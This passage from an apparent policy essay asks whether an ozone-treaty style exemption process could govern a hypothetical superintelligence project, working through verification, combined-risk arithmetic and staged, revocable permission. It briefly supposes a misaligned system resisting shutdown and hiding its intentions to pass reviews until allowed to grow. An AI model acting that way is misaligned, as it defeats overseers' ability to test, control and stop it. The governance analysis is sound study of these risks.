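If the Parties approved the project, they would attach conditions on testing, security and supervision. An American court refused to enforce the conditions on methyl bromide exemptions, so the Parties would need to put the important conditions for this project in the treaty itself. They would also need a way to check whether Norland was complying, since a breach would not release a gas like CFC-11 that could be detected in the atmosphere. Inspectors might notice a large data centre from its electricity use, but one used to train a forbidden system could look much like one used to run permitted software.

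A developer can miss failures in its own systems. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of the automated classifiers it uses to screen for misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk, according to ai.rud.is. Honest reporting by Norland would therefore not be enough, and outside monitors would need their own access to the logs.

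They might also have to work quickly, because a company that matched the four-month construction record Finke cites could build a leading data centre between two yearly inspections.

Renewal would also work differently. When the Parties stopped exempting CFCs, producers had no permission to make more. By the time Norland's permit came up for renewal, the superintelligence would already exist. If the Parties refused to renew it, somebody would have to shut the system down and account for every copy, possibly against the wishes of Norland's government. A capable enough, badly aligned system might also resist.

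The ozone rules also have no equivalent of the FLI statement's second condition, strong public support. Governments never polled the public on CFCs for inhalers. Finke finds it plausible that people in the United States and Britain support limits on AI development, but data from most countries are sparse. The Parties would also have to decide whose support counted. Norland's citizens might favour a project that could cure their parents, while people elsewhere would bear the same risk with less assurance of benefiting. TEAP's successor could not settle this, so the treaty would need a separate political step, such as approval by each Party's parliament.

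### The risk of approving several projects

The Protocol limits the harm from an exemption by limiting the tonnage. If the Parties exempt 100 tonnes of a chemical with an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of 1, they add at most 100 ODP-tonnes of damage. That is about 0.15% of the CFC-11 emitted worldwide each year between 2014 and 2016. Five such exemptions add at most 500 ODP-tonnes, and the Parties can approve less the next year.

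Now suppose that the Parties approve five superintelligence projects, and that each one independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 5% is an assumption, not an estimate. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The table shows how the combined chance depends on the number of projects and on the risk of each.

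| Risk per project | One project | Five projects | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

To keep the combined risk of five projects below 1%, the Parties would have to keep each one below about 0.2%. A panel that judged each nomination separately could recommend five projects that each seemed tolerable without noticing their combined risk. Inhaler requests did not need a cap on their combined harm, but a superintelligence treaty would need to limit the total risk or, more simply, the number of projects.

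Real projects would not be fully independent. If all five used the same flawed alignment method, they might all fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would fall to as little as 5%. If no two could fail together, it would rise to 25%. Competition could also raise each project's 5% risk by tempting developers to cut corners. The same arithmetic applies to a single project over time. If Norland's system carried a 5% risk every year and the Parties renewed its permit for five years, the total risk would again be about 23%.

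The ozone figure is also more reliable than any estimate of the risk from Norland's project. Scientists can measure how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys, and 100 tonnes is a firm upper limit. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that the project will cause a catastrophe, so one honest expert could put it at 0.1% and another at 20%.

### Staged and revocable permission

Supporters of the ozone model can reasonably reply that the Parties don't have to approve a whole project at once. They could let Norland train a small system, wait for the panel to examine it, then permit a larger one. Finke imagines governments relaxing a cap on computation in similarly gradual steps. Each permission could also lapse automatically if the panel found a stated danger, following the example of Russia's conditional solvent permission for 2009.

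How much this helps depends on how many dangerous projects the reviews would stop in time. If the original risk is *p* and the reviews stop a share *d* of the projects that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is:

*p* × (1 − *d*)

If the reviews stopped 80% of such projects, the risk from each would fall from 5% to 1%, and the combined risk of five projects would fall from 23% to 4.9%. To bring the combined risk below 1%, the reviews would have to stop about 96% of such projects.

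Staging would fail if the danger appeared suddenly. The panel could approve a fifth stage because the first four had gone well, and then find that the larger system had an ability that none of the earlier ones had shown. Smaller steps would make this less likely, but nobody knows how small they would need to be. Each review would also take time, and a government that feared a rival would press for fewer reviews.

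Staged review would also fail if a system could hide its intentions, because a misaligned system that understood the process would have a reason to behave well until it had permission to grow. Adding stages would not help, and a long record of good behaviour could even make the panel overconfident.

Finally, a permission can be revoked only if somebody can enforce the revocation. By the fourth stage, Norland's company might have spent billions, Norland's government might have started to depend on the system for defence, and thieves might have copied it. The other Parties would then need enough control over the hardware to stop the project without Norland's consent. Finke mentions proposals for governments to jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt development in the others. But Finke does not assume that such controls will exist, and expects governments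 to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Staged permission therefore works best for systems that are still weak enough for people to test and shut down. It could be a reasonable way to approach the threshold for superintelligence if the treaty also covered the systems just below that threshold. It offers much less protection once a system has crossed it.

### Whether to accept applications at all

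Norland's request would fail on the evidence available in 2026, because narrower AI might well provide the treatments and no one could show that the project was safe. This raises the question of why a treaty should provide for applications that are bound to fail.

A refusal can show applicants what their applications lack. The backers of steam plasma arc, for example, learned which data they had to supply. A panel on superintelligence could likewise publish the questions that every applicant failed to answer. This might direct research money towards measuring the risk of losing control, which Cotra considers an open scientific problem. Governments might also accept a ban more readily if the treaty let them apply for exemptions.

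A serious argument against an application procedure is that it would always give companies a condition to work towards. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the risk has fallen. A company could apply every year and would need only one approval. California's strawberry growers showed how openly an industry can press a panel for more.

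The Parties could reduce the pressure by refusing to consider any application until they had adopted a measured safety standard. Norland would then have to help develop a way to test a superintelligence before it could ask to build one. This would reverse the order the Parties followed for methyl bromide, when they invited requests before agreeing on what "economically feasible" meant.
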